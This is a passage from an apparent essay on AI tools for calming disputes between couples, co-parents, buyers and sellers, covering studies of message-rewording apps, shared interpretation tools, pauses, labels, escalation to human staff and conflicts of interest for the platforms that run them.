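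A mediator can also offer the two sides a fallback. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the other side refused to pay more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept it secret. Both sides agreed to accept it if they couldn't settle. They went back to negotiating and agreed on $270,000, $5,000 less than ChatGPT's figure. The fallback meant that neither side could hope to win by holding out, though one success can't show how often this works.

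### Tools that hold a message back

A messaging service can intervene before a hostile message arrives. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat app built for couples that checks each message for insults, accusations and commands. If it finds one, it holds the message and shows the sender a pop-up that the partner can't see. The sender can rewrite the message or press "skip" to send it unchanged. A separate button gives a private explanation of what both partners may be feeling. Either partner can therefore be prompted to revise a message, and either can ask for help interpreting the exchange.

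Chan and colleagues recruited couples who often argued by text and analysed the answers of 31 people. The couples discussed real disagreements of medium intensity in 16-minute sessions, one without help and one with each of three versions of the app. One version only announced "Verbal aggression detected", another added a suggested rewording in a neutral tone, and the last offered a rewording in a warm tone, with praise for using it.

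Participants rated their communication at 5.00 on a seven-point scale without help and at 5.71 with either kind of suggestion. The bare warning scored 5.29, which was not significantly better than no help. Only the warm version significantly improved participants' ratings of how well they understood themselves and their partner.

These ratings come from people who could see which version they were using. One said they had deliberately typed aggressive messages to see what the app would suggest. In a later phase, seven couples used the app in arguments at home. Several people then preferred the neutral version, because they had no patience for a long, kind message when they were furious. Some also doubted that a couple in the middle of a fight would switch to a special app.

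A shared tool has one advantage over a private assistant. Chan and colleagues suggest that people can soften their words without seeming to give in to their partner, because they are responding to the app. The drawback is that an AI system reads every message before the partner does.

Separated parents can already buy something similar. OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter AI* describes a feature in a co-parenting app that spots language likely to escalate a conflict and helps the user reword it. The company says the other parent never sees the flags, the suggestions are optional, and drafts stay private until the user sends them. These are the company's own descriptions of its product, and they don't show that parents who use it fight less.

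So far, independent research offers little evidence that parenting apps calm disputes. *Popular post-separation parenting smartphone apps* evaluated nine apps by having mediators play former couples in bitter conflict while completing common tasks. This method can test whether an app is easy to use, but not whether it calms real parents. Australian National University's *post separation parenting apps* warns that the apps may reduce conflict or make it worse, and that an app that works for one family may not work for another.

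Many of these apps can also export messages as legal records. A parent who expects a judge to read the conversation may hold back an insult, but may also write mainly to impress the judge.

### Finding out what the other person meant

Each young couple who tested *ASIDE* brought a text argument more than a week old. The system turned the argument into a short cartoon, with thought bubbles showing an AI's guesses about what each partner had been feeling. Each partner first corrected the guesses about themselves, then separately edited the guesses about the other. They could see each other's versions and watch the scene together only after both had finished.

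One woman took "let's cool down for a bit" to mean the start of a long silence, but her partner had meant a short break from the conversation. Neither person's assistant could have settled this from the text alone, because only the sender knew which was meant.

Participants changed or rejected 35% of the AI's guesses about their own feelings, although the AI had read the whole conversation and a note from each partner. An assistant that has only one side's account could do worse. After the session, participants were clearly more confident that they understood their partner. Their scores for taking the partner's perspective rose less, and that increase was not quite statistically significant. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether participants' understanding was accurate. The session took an hour, which one participant thought was too long for a small quarrel.

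A woman interviewed before the system was built said that she and her partner had each consulted an AI about a conflict. She described "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other", and said her partner's AI had made the conflict worse after hearing only his side.

A quicker alternative would be to let the assistants ask each other what a message meant. Before telling the buyer that the seller is making a threat, the buyer's assistant could ask the seller's, "Is this a threat to report the buyer, or a description of the site's rules?" The seller would confirm the answer, since the seller's assistant might also guess wrong. The service could also stop an assistant from replying until it had read the whole conversation, similar to the block that worked for group orders in *Worse Together*.

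If readers misread 5% of messages, a channel that caught four out of five misreadings would lower the chance of at least one in a ten-message dispute from 40% to about 10%. It would also show the sender how the message had come across, which ordinary parties need to know to recover in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

However, people can lie about what they meant. A seller could make a threat, let it frighten the buyer, and then deny it through the official channel. Asking also reveals to the seller that the buyer is worried about being reported. Assistants should therefore ask what a message means without explaining why the user wants to know.

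### Pauses and message limits

A pause may lower reactivity if people calm down while they wait, an effect the earlier equations with a delay left out. The closest test here is the bare warning in *SpeakSoftly*, which had no clear effect. But that pause lasted only as long as it took to dismiss a pop-up, so the result is weak evidence about waiting an hour or overnight.

A service can make a pause easier to interpret than one person can. If the buyer's assistant holds a reply until morning, the seller may think the buyer is ignoring them. If the marketplace announces that both sides can write again at nine o'clock, neither has to wonder what the silence means. Waiting may still hurt only one side, as when a buyer misses the deadline for a refund while the seller keeps the money. The service could suspend such deadlines during the pause and let urgent messages through.

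Limits on the number or length of messages would address a different problem, the amount of text an assistant can produce. A word limit would protect readers from long messages without requiring the platform to judge anyone's tone.

A limit on the number of messages would stop an unstable pair before hostility grew very far, though it would not change the loop gain. However, nobody can answer the final message, so its sender could include an insult without risking a hostile reply. A service could restrict that message to an offer, with no room for comments, but it would need an exception for someone who has to send new evidence.

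### Labels and rules for the assistants

A platform could label every message its assistants write, so that people no longer had to guess, often wrongly, whether AI was involved. The label might make a threat somewhat less upsetting, but it might also make an apology less convincing. People could avoid the label by copying text from another app, so a missing label would be weak evidence that a person wrote the message.

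A label that only mentions AI also leaves out the assistant's instructions, which are the most useful information. Able and Baker needed to see these instructions before they could trust each other's agents. Two people with separate chatbots can't check each other's instructions, but a company that runs both assistants can. The company could show both sides a rule such as "this assistant will not make a threat without its user's approval", and enforce it.

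The company should display only the shared rule, because the full instructions might include the lowest refund the buyer would accept. The rule would also restrict what each assistant may do for its user. A buyer might accept that if the seller's assistant were equally restricted, but would have good reason to leave the platform if the rule applied only to the buyer's assistant.

### When a person should take over

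AI may be able to detect when a dispute needs human help. Hale and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded jersey disputes and rate the need for intervention after each exchange, without seeing the outcome. Disputes that ended in impasse averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.2 for those that settled, and their scores rose over time. These averages don't show how many false alarms a marketplace would get, or whether human intervention would have led to a settlement.

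In the September experiment, untrained human mediators did no better than no mediator, which suggests caution about who takes over. Professional mediators might do much better, but they are scarce and expensive. A marketplace could let its human staff decide small refunds, which would end the dispute even if the staff were not good at calming people. But if angry messages were the quickest way to reach those staff, users would learn to send them. A button for requesting a person would avoid rewarding hostility.

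### Who can refuse, and who is in charge

These designs need both sides' cooperation, but one side may not be free to refuse. In the *ASIDE* study, each partner consented separately, and either could end the session for both. The study excluded couples with a history of partner violence. *ASIDE* recommends that such systems check each person's willingness in private, let people withhold some of what they have written, and pause if one partner becomes coercive.

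An employee in a dispute over unpaid wages can formally reject any proposal, but may need money for rent while the employer can wait, so an AI mediator that keeps suggesting trades could make matters worse. If the employee is owed the full amount, settling for half the wages and a good reference is a loss, even if the conversation is friendly. The mediator should say when a claim isn't a matter for compromise and tell the employee where to get independent advice.

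Control of the mediator raises a similar problem. A marketplace that earns its fees from sellers has a reason to keep them happy, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the marketplace's mediator favors sellers. In a legal debate that Yang and Nyarko describe, critics argue that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, while defenders reply that the law already governs people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the criticism has less force when the go-between serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from their information. Their argument might fit a court portal better than a marketplace.

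If one company supplied both assistants and the mediator, it would hold each side's private version of events, lowest offer and doubts. It could keep these in separate systems, delete them after the dispute, and let outsiders check whether one side systematically gets better results. But users would still depend on the company to keep its promises, and a single leak could expose both sides.

The risk is greatest when people can't choose another channel. Some judges order separated parents in bitter conflicts to communicate mainly through a co-parenting app. The app's records may protect a parent from abuse, but an abusive parent can also use the app to keep pressuring the other. A parent who is afraid of the other needs a way to ask the court for a different arrangement without the other parent seeing the request in the app.
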